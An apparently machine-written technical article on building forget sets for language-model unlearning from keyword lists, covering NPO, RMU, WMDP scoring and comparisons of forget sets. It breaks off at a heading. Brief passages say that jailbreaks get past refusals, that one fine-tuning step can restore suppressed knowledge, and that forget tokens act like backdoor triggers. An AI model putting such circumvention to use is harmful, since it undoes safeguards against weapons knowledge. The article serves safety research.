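# Building forget sets for language model unlearning from keyword lists, and how well the removal holds up

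## What a forget set is and how removal is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge, without training a new model from scratch. The idea grew out of European data protection rules, which give people a right to demand erasure of their data. A company that has already trained a model on someone's records needs a way to comply. Researchers now also use the term for making a large language model lose a whole domain, such as the biology needed to build a weapon, while it keeps its other abilities.

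Only whoever trains a model can leave the domain out of its training data. For a finished model, this means repeating the training run, which *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) calls often impractical. Training the model to refuse dangerous questions is cheaper, but it leaves the knowledge in place, and attackers can get around the refusals. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues for unlearning because a jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model no longer has. Its main case is a company that serves a model over the internet and keeps the weights private. That company can unlearn as the last step before release and still offer the original model to vetted virologists or security staff. It would probably need to, because much of the knowledge is useful for defence as well as attack. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning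 for AI Safety* (2025) treats this dual use as a central reason why unlearning cannot be a complete safety solution.

An unlearning method needs examples of what to forget, called the forget set. Most methods also use a retain set, which is text meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The algorithm has no definition of the domain beyond these two sets. Liu and colleagues point out that the forget set need not come from the model's own training data. It can be a sample of representative documents, or text that a language model wrote about the concept. This is why keyword lists and machine-written text can be used to build one.

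In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals that usually share one name. Untraining undoes the effect of the particular documents in the forget set, while unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole concept of which those documents are a sample. In the definition they sketch, D is the training data, S<sup>full</sup> is every example of the concept in D, and the forget set S is some part of S<sup>full</sup>. Unlearning succeeds if it yields a model indistinguishable from one trained on D without S<sup>full</sup>. They note that when S is smaller than S<sup>full</sup>, it does not uniquely specify the concept.

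Fifty articles on beekeeping are equally a sample of writing about insects or about small farms, and the articles alone don't show which of these subjects should be removed. People also disagree about the boundaries of dangerous subjects. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) gives the example of removing all high school chemistry to rule out a harmful use, which it describes as likely overbroad.

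A keyword-matched forget set (existing documents that contain terms from a list) fits the definition even less well. Triantafillou and colleagues assume that every document in S belongs to the concept. A keyword search for "hive" also returns novels and software manuals, so its precision, the share of selected documents that belong to the domain, is below 100%. It also misses articles about bees that don't use the word, which lowers recall, the share of the domain that is selected. The unlearning method then has to generalise further from a less reliable sample.

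### The objective

Most methods that retrain the weights minimise a sum of two terms. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) writes the sum in a form that covers many of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\big[\ell(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, D<sub>f</sub> is the forget set and D<sub>r</sub> is the retain set. In a plain document, x is a stretch of text and y is what comes next. 𝔼 means an average over the set. The retain loss ℓ is the ordinary language model training loss, which is low when the model gives y a high probability. Methods differ in their forget loss ℓ<sub>f</sub>, and λ sets how much the retain term counts.

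The formula offers little protection against a poorly chosen forget set. It only averages over the set, so a harmless document counts as much as a dangerous one. The retain term can offset this, but only to the extent that the retain set covers similar material.

The simplest forget loss is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to lower the probability of the forget-set text step by step. This loss has no lower bound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that with gradient ascent, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

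### How NPO and RMU use forget-set text

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and treats each forget-set passage as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and compares the probability that the current model, π<sub>θ</sub>, gives the passage with the probability under the frozen copy:

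$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Lowering the ratio lowers the loss. The useful part is what happens to the size of each update, which equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

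At the start, the two models give the passage the same probability, so W is 1 and NPO does the same thing as gradient ascent. Once the passage's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, W is about 0.18 if β is 1. W keeps shrinking as the probability falls further, so NPO largely stops changing passages it has already made unlikely. With a smaller β, W shrinks less. At β = 0.1, the same tenfold drop leaves W at about 0.89, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

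They usually ran NPO with a retain loss added, and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. They were surprised that raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability. Raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. They guess that the retain text preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts. TOFU is an easier setting than a real domain because its forget set is exactly the text from which the model learned the facts, which nobody has for a real domain.

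Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, ignores output probabilities and works on activations, the vectors of numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. It goes as follows. Keep a frozen copy of the model. Draw one random direction u, a vector of length 1, and hold it fixed. Run a forget-set text through the model being changed, read off the activations at one chosen layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), and measure their squared distance from c·u, where c is a large constant. Then run a retain-set text through both copies and measure how far their activations have drifted apart. The loss adds the two:

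$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t\in x_f}\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t\in x_r}\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{0}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

M<sub>θ</sub>(t) and M<sub>0</sub>(t) are the activations at token t in the model being trained and the frozen model, L<sub>f</sub> and L<sub>r</sub> are the lengths of the texts in tokens, and α has the same role as λ. Training updates only the chosen layer and the two before it. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain that this works because the later layers receive roughly the same meaningless vector whatever the text was, which lowers the model's confidence in its next token and makes its answers wrong or nonsensical.

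RMU averages its forget loss over every token, so when a keyword selects a biology paper, the acknowledgements count as much as the methods. Li and colleagues collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but found that RMU performed better without them, because text close to the forget set risked teaching the model the knowledge it was meant to forget. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. This gives little protection to harmless knowledge close to the forgotten domain, which is where careless document selection does damage.

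Both methods accept plain documents, which is what a keyword search returns. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) excludes several other methods from its WMDP tests because they need forget data in the form of dialogue.

Later experiments also use two other methods. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Representation Rerouting (RR), which is related to RMU but pushes activations on the target text to be orthogonal to the original ones instead of towards a random vector. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduces Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains the model to continue forget-set text more as it would after a prompt describing a novice and less as it would after one describing an expert.

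### WMDP and MMLU

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from threat models, which describe how an attacker would proceed and where a language model could help. The biology threat model covers conceiving, designing, building, testing and releasing a threat, with an emphasis on agents that could cause a pandemic. The cybersecurity questions follow an attack from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine, and the chemistry questions run from procurement to deployment. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

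The exam questions cost over 200,000 US dollars to develop. This cost is separate from that of the forget set, so a cheaper forget set does not remove it.

WMDP is designed as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Its questions target precursors, neighbours or components of that knowledge, and exclude material judged sensitive. The paper kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test, and one model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with RMU. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks the dangerous knowledge, at least in biology. The paper measured chemistry knowledge but did not unlearn it, because it was unclear whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

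The model gets each question without worked examples, and its answer is whichever of A, B, C and D it rates most probable. Guessing gives 25%, so accuracy should fall towards 25% after unlearning. Accuracy well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model has to know the right answer to avoid it reliably. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across academic subjects, should not drop. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, from November 2026, still uses this rule. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports 1 minus WMDP accuracy as "unlearning effectiveness", so a model that guesses scores 0.75.

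RMU did well by this measure on three open models. The figures are percentages correct, before and after:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

In each domain, Zephyr kept about a sixth of its original advantage over the 25% score expected from guessing. The steady MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects, because it covers so many that a collapse in two of them barely changes it. Scores on virology and computer security, the subjects nearest the target, dropped sharply, while those on college biology and college computer science held up.

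These results provide little direct evidence about keyword lists. The biology forget set consisted of papers that the question writers had used, and the cyber set came from a filtered crawl of GitHub, the code-hosting site. The biology set in particular probably fits its exam more closely than a set built by keyword search would.

### Suppression, removal and the two ways to fail

A score near 25% can mean removal, where the knowledge is gone and nobody can recover it from the weights, or suppression, where the model no longer gives the answer but the weights still contain it. The exam measures only the model's output, so the score can't show which occurred.

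Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. They class NPO as removal because it descends from gradient ascent, and RMU as suppression. They warn, however, that many methods intended to remove knowledge may behave like suppression. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level of its scale, behavioural suppression. *Position* (2026) prefers not to call suppressing outputs or scrambling activations "unlearning" at all.

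Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge after RMU and found little. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance, and an automated search for jailbreak prompts failed after 2,500 steps, though it had succeeded on the original model in under 50. Even so, they conceded that a method that changes three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Suppressing knowledge without removing it is acceptable for a company that keeps the weights private and serves the model itself, provided the suppression resists prompting and the company unlearns again after any fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) cites work in which a single fine-tuning step restored forgotten knowledge.

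Target knowledge can survive either because the forget set missed it or because the method failed to erase what the forget set contained. Suppose a beekeeping forget set covers hive construction but omits queen rearing. If the unlearned model still answers questions about hives, the method is at fault and a longer keyword list will not help. If it fails on hives but answers questions about queens, the likely cause is the selection of the forget set. The method may still be partly at fault, since unlearning in the strict sense of Triantafillou and colleagues should generalise from hives to queens, and a better method might have done so.

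The cleaner way to tell whether a poor score comes from the forget set or the unlearning method is to hold one fixed and vary the other. Li and colleagues' comparison on Zephyr-7B comes close to doing this for methods. RMU lowered biology accuracy to 31.2%, while an earlier method called LLMU left it at 59.5% and cut MMLU from 58.1% to 44.7%. Since RMU worked with the biology papers, they were evidently adequate, which suggests that LLMU's poor result came from the method. A keyword-matched set can't be assumed adequate, so a poor score could come from either the documents or the method.

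## How a keyword list is turned into a forget set

Someone who wants a model to forget beekeeping, but has no expert to choose the texts, can start from a list of keywords. They then extend the list, choose a collection of documents to search, decide how many matches a document needs to be included, and clean up the resulting set. There is no standard method, so the steps below combine the practices of several research groups, most of which used keywords for only part of the process.

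### Choosing and extending the terms

The first terms, or seeds, can come from a glossary, a textbook's index or the builder's own knowledge. Good seeds are words that people rarely use outside the domain, such as "varroa", the name of a mite that infests bee colonies. Beekeepers also use "queen", "frame" and "smoker" every day, but searching for those words alone mostly finds texts about other things.

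A handful of seed keywords will miss a lot, so the builder extends the list. If the builder already has some relevant documents, a language model can extract terms from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by running Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, over the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. They wanted to filter training data rather than to unlearn, but the same method can produce keywords for a forget set. However, their list came from a set based on experts' work, so its success would not show that someone could write an equally good list from scratch without experts' help.

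The other source of terms is a model's own output. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes a method that starts from a single target name and prompts the model for 5 to 10 short statements about it. It then takes a neighbouring entity and prompts for statements about its relation to the target. Repeating this reaches entities several steps away. The method turns the results into questions and answers for unlearning without searching a corpus, but the prompting steps could also supply search terms.

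Each round of adding related terms to the keyword list raises recall but may lower precision. Expanding from "varroa" can add "formic acid", which beekeepers use against the mite, but expanding from "formic acid" can add "leather tanning", which is unrelated to beekeeping. Deciding where to stop still requires knowledge of the domain.

### Choosing the corpus and the matching rule

The precision of a keyword search depends as much on the corpus as on the list. Almost any document containing "hive" on a beekeeping forum is about beekeeping, while the same search on GitHub mostly returns code for Apache Hive, a data-processing system. A large web crawl contains more beekeeping documents than a forum does, but they make up a tiny share of it, so high precision is much harder to reach.

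Small choices in how keywords are matched also have large effects on the forget set. A search for the letters "hive" also matches every "archive". Requiring a whole-word match fixes this but misses "beehive" and "hives", so the builder has to list those separately.

The simplest matching rule accepts a document if it contains any one term. A stricter rule requires several distinct terms, because "smoker", "queen" and "frame" are unlikely to appear together in a text that isn't about bees. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of two. Both rules favour long documents, which have more room for stray matches. A density rule counts matches per thousand words instead, which favours short documents. One mention in a 50-word caption gives a density of 20, while ten mentions in a 5,000-word guide give a density of 2.

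Another choice is whether to match keywords against whole documents or pieces of them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cut the WMDP biology papers into 598,933 pieces of roughly 190 words, about 24 per paper. If a paper qualifies because three terms appear in its methods section, most of its pieces may contain none of them. Matching whole documents also causes problems when training uses only the start of each text. Li and colleagues cut every sample to 200 characters when they tested LLMU, and Dang and colleagues capped biology texts at 512 tokens for RMU. A paper can then qualify because of a term on page ten but contribute only its abstract. Cutting the documents up before matching is safer.

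### A worked example

In this invented example, a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 2,000 are about beekeeping. Recall is the share of those 2,000 that a rule finds.

| Rule | Selected | On target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one term | 20,000 | 1,800 | 9% | 90% |
| Three distinct terms | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 45% |
| Any one term, then a classifier | 2,256 | 1,710 | 75.8% | 85.5% |

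The first rule finds nearly all the beekeeping texts, but 18,200 of the 20,000 documents it selects are about something else. As a result, 91% of the weight in the forget loss falls on harmless text.

The second rule is too narrow. It lets only 100 harmless documents into the forget set, but it misses 1,100 beekeeping texts. This may matter little if the 900 it catches cover the same facts. But texts with three specialist terms are probably longer and more technical than average, so the forget set may leave out almost all short practical advice.

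The third rule passes the 20,000 matches to a classifier, a program that predicts whether each document is about beekeeping. This classifier keeps 95% of the documents that are about beekeeping (1,710 of 1,800) and 3% of the others (546 of 18,200). Precision rises from 9% to about 76%, and recall falls by less than five percentage points.

The keyword search is useful even with a classifier, because it raises the share of on-target documents from 0.2% to 9% before the classifier starts. With the same error rates on the whole corpus, the classifier would keep 1,900 on-target documents and 29,940 others, for a precision of 6%. That figure is probably somewhat too low, since random documents are easier to reject than ones that contain beekeeping words, and the classifier's error rate on them would probably be well below 3%. Even so, the search leaves the classifier 50 times fewer documents to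 process. The search also limits recall, because the classifier can only discard documents and so cannot recover the 200 beekeeping texts that the search missed.

The measures above count documents, but unlearning is meant to remove facts. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applies the same two measures, precision and recall, to facts in TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Everything the model learned about 20 of these authors is available as a list of 400 questions with answers. A fact in a forget set counts only if both its attribute and its value are right. The study combines precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. The three rules above would have F1 scores of 0.16, 0.60 and 0.80, while the largest set in the study, with 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, reached only 0.195. These sets were machine-written, so the result doesn't test keyword matching, but it does show that a large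 forget set can still score poorly.

### Classifiers, duplicates and the retain set

For the classifier stage, a builder can train a small model on labelled examples or write a prompt for a large one. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. Their results show how much a real keyword list can over-select. The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a later phase. In the later phase, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, leaving 4.96% of all documents.

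The list was designed to err on the side of removing too much, which makes sense for a training filter. When the filter removes a harmless document, the model loses only one text among millions. In a forget set, the same document does damage because the unlearning method trains the model against it. A list made for filtering therefore probably needs a stricter rule for selecting documents when it is used for unlearning.

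Prompting takes less labour, but the prompt has to define the domain. Li and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, to rate computer-security passages from 0 to 10 and kept those that scored 9 or 10. Their prompt distinguishes text that contains usable procedures from text that is merely about the subject, such as licences, textbooks and lists of resources. Keyword matching can't separate the two, since both use the same words.

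The threshold then has the same effect as the number of required terms. *Confess What You Know* similarly uses a threshold to discard facts that the model doesn't reliably reproduce. It uses the looser of two thresholds because the stricter one leaves a smaller set with lower recall.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Web pages and code files circulate in many copies, and a text that appears 50 times in the forget set has 50 times the weight of one that appears once. Removing parts that contain no domain knowledge also helps. When Li and colleagues made practice forget sets for economics, law and physics from openly licensed textbooks, they dropped tables of contents, acknowledgements, indexes, citations, links and most equations and exercises.

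Finally, the builder has to keep text about the target topic out of the retain set, or the method will train the model to both forget and preserve the same material. For WMDP's biology retain set, Li and colleagues sampled general biology papers, excluding those in the forget set and any that matched keywords for the exam's topics. For the cyber retain set, they searched GitHub for six ordinary subjects, including databases and web development.

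This separates topics better than vocabulary. Dang and colleagues sampled 1,000 documents from each set and found that, on average, 20.8% of the words in a biology retain document also occur in a forget document. For cyber, the average was 27.5%. For pairs of adjacent words, the averages were 5.5% for biology and 12.3% for cyber. They then ran Adaptive RMU, their variant of RMU, with these retain sets in place of Wikitext. At most layers it barely worked, and biology accuracy stayed close to the original 63.7%. At the two layers where biology accuracy fell below 30%, MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. They attribute the failure to the overlap, which is plausible, but they kept the settings they had chosen for Wikitext and did not vary the overlap.

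Excluding every listed term from the retain set can damage unrelated knowledge when a term is ambiguous. If "hive" appears throughout the forget set and nowhere in the retain set, no training example helps preserve the model's answers about Apache Hive. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that unlearned models can fail on a harmless question when it contains a single token from the forget set. They compare such tokens to the triggers of a backdoor attack, in which a planted word sets off bad behaviour. They did not study keyword-matched sets, but the risk there may well be greater, because every document in such a set contains at least one listed term. A sensible compromise is to exclude documents that use "hive" in the beekeeping sense from the retain set and include some that use it in the software sense.

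### How the released sets came about

Researchers have released several forget sets that later experiments compare, but a set's name is a poor guide to how it was made.

| Forget set | Source | How the makers selected the text | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | PubMed | Papers behind the exam questions | 24,453 papers |
| WMDP cyber | GitHub | Keyword search, then a model's rating of at least 9 out of 10 | About 1,000 rows |
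| Pile biology | The Pile | A model's label, "Cellular Biology" or not | 7,558 sequences |
| CTFTime | CTFtime website | All write-ups longer than 150 characters | Just over 18,000 write-ups |

The WMDP biology forget set contains papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, and was built without a keyword search. Keywords were used only for the retain set.

The WMDP cyber forget set began as a keyword search. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for about twenty phrases, some of which also have ordinary uses in engineering or defensive security, and then applied the Mixtral rating. The released version has only about 1,000 rows, compared with 24,500 for biology, in *WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use both the cyber and biology sets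 as expert-curated sets. For the cyber set, that description is at best half right, because people chose the phrases and wrote the prompt, but a search function and a language model picked the passages.

Tamirisa and colleagues made the other two sets in the table. In the original description of the biology set, a language model called openchat-3.5 labelled sequences from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, as belonging to "Cellular Biology" or not. Of 49,984 sequences, 7,558 went into the forget set and the other 42,426 into the retain set. Zhu and colleagues describe the set as filtered with the keyword "Biology", which suggests a search for that word, but the classifier used it as a category, so a passage could qualify without containing it.

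The CTFTime set comes from a website that archives write-ups of capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve hacking puzzles. Tamirisa and colleagues requested the pages numbered 1 to 39,181 and kept the write-ups with more than 150 characters. They relied on the site's subject instead of matching terms. The set worked poorly as a forget set in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where unlearning with it heavily damaged general ability.

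Zhu and colleagues also built a set of computer science papers by giving each paper to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asking it to answer "True" or "False" to whether the paper belonged to that domain. The sets they call "keyword-based" consist of 20,000 statements that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given the word "biosecurity" or "cybersecurity". Among the forget sets they compare, only the WMDP cyber set, which they classify as expert-curated, began with a literal keyword search.

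"Cellular Biology" and "Computer Science" are also much broader than the dangerous knowledge that WMDP tests. Even a classifier that applied these labels perfectly would produce an over-broad forget set, because precision is measured against the domain to be forgotten, not the label in the prompt.

None of these sets shows what a plain keyword list would do by itself. The WMDP cyber set comes closest, but the strict rating after the search may have removed most of the search's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues matched terms more literally, but they used their list to remove training text rather than to build a forget set.

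### What a keyword search misses

A keyword list misses some text in the domain no matter how long it gets. For example, a passage on beekeeping can explain how to move "the colony" into "a bigger box before the spring flowers" without using any listed term. Adding "colony" and "box" to the list would catch this passage, but also many unrelated texts about ants, empires and packaging.

Keyword lists also miss relevant text in other languages. A hive is "ruche" in French and "Bienenstock" in German, so an English list finds almost nothing in either language, although a model may have learned the same facts from those texts. Translating the list is easy, but the translated terms bring their own ambiguities. For example, "ruche" is also an English word for a strip of gathered fabric.

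Keyword search can't find knowledge that no document states. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) defines an ideal forget set as the on-target training text plus everything equivalent to it, including paraphrases and logical consequences that may appear nowhere in the training data. Suppose a model has learned that bees cluster together in winter and that the cluster moves upwards as it eats. It can still infer that emergency food belongs above the cluster, even if the forget set contained every article on winter feeding. To block the inference, the builder would have to add the harmless premises to the forget set, which would make the selection too broad again.

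A keyword search also doesn't account for what the model knows. Some matched documents may contain facts that the model never learned, and training against them can do harm without removing anything. *Confess What You Know* therefore checks each fact against the model before using it, which mainly improves precision. A keyword pipeline could add a similar check, but it would need questions about each document as well as a list of terms.

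### Labour and cost

The cost of having experts curate a forget set is uncertain. Zhu and colleagues cite WMDP when they write that it may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but WMDP's figure covers only the exam questions. Li and colleagues give no separate figure for the forget sets, and the biology set was partly a by-product of the exam, since the question writers had already found the papers. In a domain without such an exam, experts would have to find and read the papers themselves.

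Zhu and colleagues are more convincing about what the work involves. Curators define a threat model, choose subfields, find good databases and filter them, and little of this can be reused for the next domain.

Keyword matching needs only ordinary processors and splits easily across many machines. The classifier takes more computation, but O'Brien and colleagues put it at only 0.83% of what they used to train the model. Their full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that is under $9,000 for a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. Most forget sets could come from a much smaller search.

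Checking the result is harder to automate. Precision is the easy part to check. A beekeeper could read 200 randomly chosen documents from the third set in the worked example in perhaps a day, and the share on target would usually fall within 6 percentage points of the true 76%.

Recall is much harder to check this way. The 200 missing documents are among the 980,000 that the search rejected, so the beekeeper would have to read about 4,900 rejected documents to find one. It is more practical to gather, say, 100 on-target documents from another source, such as a course reading list, and count how many the keyword list finds. These documents must not have been used to write the list. For instance, testing O'Brien and colleagues' list on the WMDP biology papers would overstate its recall, because its terms came from those papers.

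## Experiments that swap the forget set and keep the method fixed

To test whether training against a forget set makes a model forget the domain, researchers apply the same unlearning method to copies of the same model and change only the forget set. Precision and recall don't measure this because they describe only what the set contains.

Zhu and colleagues swapped the forget set and kept each unlearning method fixed to test whether a language model could write a forget set that works as well as an expert-curated one. They used two open models from 2024, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and three unlearning methods: RMU, RR and ELM. They tried to remove knowledge of biosecurity, cybersecurity and the Harry Potter novels, and always used Wikitext as the retain set.

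### The textbook pipeline and its competitors

Their main forget set is built from only the name of a domain. GPT-4o-mini first lists 10 subdomains. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences: elementary school pupils, high school pupils, undergraduates and PhD students. It then writes five textbook chapters on each of the 800 bullet points, 4,000 in all. The last step splits the chapters into sentences and keeps the 20,000 longest. For beekeeping, one subdomain might be queen rearing, with a chapter for children on what a queen does and one for PhD students on the genetics of mating.

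Each printed example is several sentences long, so the pieces may really be short paragraphs. The examples also contain little that seems dangerous. In the biosecurity set, one is about tea and health customs in Asian cultures, and another recommends that biosecurity programmes work with indigenous peoples. If these are typical, the set has low precision for the knowledge that WMDP tests.

Zhu and colleagues compared the textbook sets with WMDP's own forget sets, the CTFTime write-ups of hacking contests, and their own "Keyword" and "Filter" sets, whose names are misleading. The "Keyword" sets are short facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a single word after naming five subdomains, so results from them are not evidence about keyword lists.

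The "Filter" sets do contain existing documents, which a language model sorted by a broad subject label, but the paper gives two accounts of their origin. According to the main text, GPT-4o-mini selected relevant samples from The Pile and TxT360, another large public text collection. According to the appendix, which is more specific and probably right, the biology set is the one from Tamirisa and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini sorted only the computer science papers.

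### The utility score

Zhu and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability in one number, which they call unlearning utility:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

S<sub>f</sub> is the percentage change in accuracy on the target exam. S<sub>r</sub> is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). A model whose accuracy is unchanged on the target exam and the general tests scores 0.

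With the WMDP biology papers as the forget set, RMU lowered Mistral's accuracy on the biology exam from 67.5% to 30.9%, a relative fall of 54.2%, and lowered its general ability by 5.2%. Half of 54.2 minus half of 5.2 gives a utility of 24.5. The Keyword set lowered general ability by about as much, 4.8%, but left accuracy at 45.7%, so its utility was 13.7.

The score has a natural ceiling, because forgetting should not take accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Averaged over the two models, reaching 25% with no loss of performance elsewhere would give a utility of about 32 for biosecurity but only about 22 for cybersecurity, where the models' starting accuracy was lower. A utility of 17 is therefore a much better result in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. However, the score keeps rising when accuracy falls below 25%. The Keyword cyber set scored 22.1 on Mistral with RMU, above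 that model's ceiling of 19.9, because accuracy fell to 23.0%.

Equal weights can also hide serious damage. With RR on Mistral, the Filter biology set lowered MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to 28.6%, which is close to guessing, but its utility was still 11.

Zhu and colleagues searched for good settings separately for each combination of model, method and forget set. For RMU, they tried 18 combinations of settings with four random seeds each. They reported the average of the three configurations with the highest utility. They measured that utility with the same WMDP questions that supplied the final score, so every set looks better than it would with settings chosen in advance. The advantage is probably greatest for sets whose results vary a lot between runs, because their best runs are further above their average. The need for exam questions also limits the practical savings from the textbook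 pipeline. The pipeline itself needs no experts, but someone removing a new domain would have no exam for choosing the settings, and writing one is expensive.

The runs were also short. RMU took four texts per step for at most 100 steps, so it used no more than 400 texts from any set. A set's total size therefore mattered little for RMU, and the results depended on the content of a few hundred texts drawn at random.

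### Whether the textbooks match the expert sets

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the textbook sets perform comparably to the expert-curated ones. Averaging utility over the six pairs of model and method gives a more mixed picture:

| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| Textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Filter | 14.5 | 7.4 |
| Keyword | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| CTFTime | – | 4.3 |

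Some of the general-ability figures behind these utilities don't follow from the test scores printed beside them, mostly for RMU and for ELM on Llama 3. Recomputing the utilities from the test scores changes no average by more than about 0.2, so the ranking stays the same.

In biosecurity, the WMDP papers beat the textbook set in five of the six pairs. The average gap was 4.6, which corresponds to about 6 percentage points of exam accuracy. The largest gap was with RMU on Llama 3, where accuracy fell to 27.8% with the papers but only to 49.2% with the textbook set. Part of the papers' lead may come from their close fit with the exam rather than from better coverage of the domain.

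In cybersecurity, the two sets are roughly equal, and the textbook set has the higher average only because of one bad run. With RR on Mistral, the WMDP cyber set reduced the score on school mathematics from 50.2% to 3.7%, and its utility fell to 2.0. Without RR on Mistral, the WMDP set averages 17.6 and the textbook set 16.8. The WMDP set scores higher in four of the five remaining comparisons, and the textbook set leads by less than a point in the other, ELM on Mistral.

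This is also the closest the comparison comes to a test of keyword matching, and the result is encouraging. The WMDP cyber set began with a keyword search and worked roughly as well as the other sets, although nobody tested the search results without the strict rating that followed.

CTFTime also caused the mathematics collapse in other runs. With RMU, the mathematics score fell from 50.2% to 4.5% on Mistral and from 75.3% to 1.8% on Llama 3, while MMLU barely changed on Mistral. Hacking write-ups and code resemble mathematics solutions in their numbers, symbols and step-by-step working. The retain set, Wikitext, contains little of this, which may be why it didn't protect mathematical ability. Adding mathematics to the retain set would be sensible when the forget set is built from code.

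The Filter sets provide the clearest evidence that a broad label does harm. With RR on Mistral, the Filter and Keyword biology sets both lowered exam accuracy to 37.5%, but the Filter set left MMLU at 28.6%, compared with 58.6% for the Keyword set. The broad label "Cellular Biology" is a more likely cause of the lower MMLU score than the style of academic writing. The Filter set also lowered the college biology score from 72.9% to 25.0%, whereas the WMDP set, which also consists of academic papers, left MMLU at 59.4% while lowering exam accuracy further, to 28.0%.

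The short machine-written facts were the least predictable. With RMU, the Keyword cyber set scored 22.1 on Mistral but 4.1 on Llama 3, and the Keyword biology set did not lower Llama 3's exam accuracy, which went from 71.0% to 71.2%. The textbook set beat the Keyword biology set in all six biosecurity pairs. A forget set's results on one model are therefore a poor guide to how it will work on another.

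They also tried a fourth method, Max Entropy, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-set text. They left it out of the main results because the models lost fluency. Including it would have widened the gap in biosecurity, since the WMDP papers scored 15.4 on Mistral and the textbook set scored 6.1.

### Harry Potter

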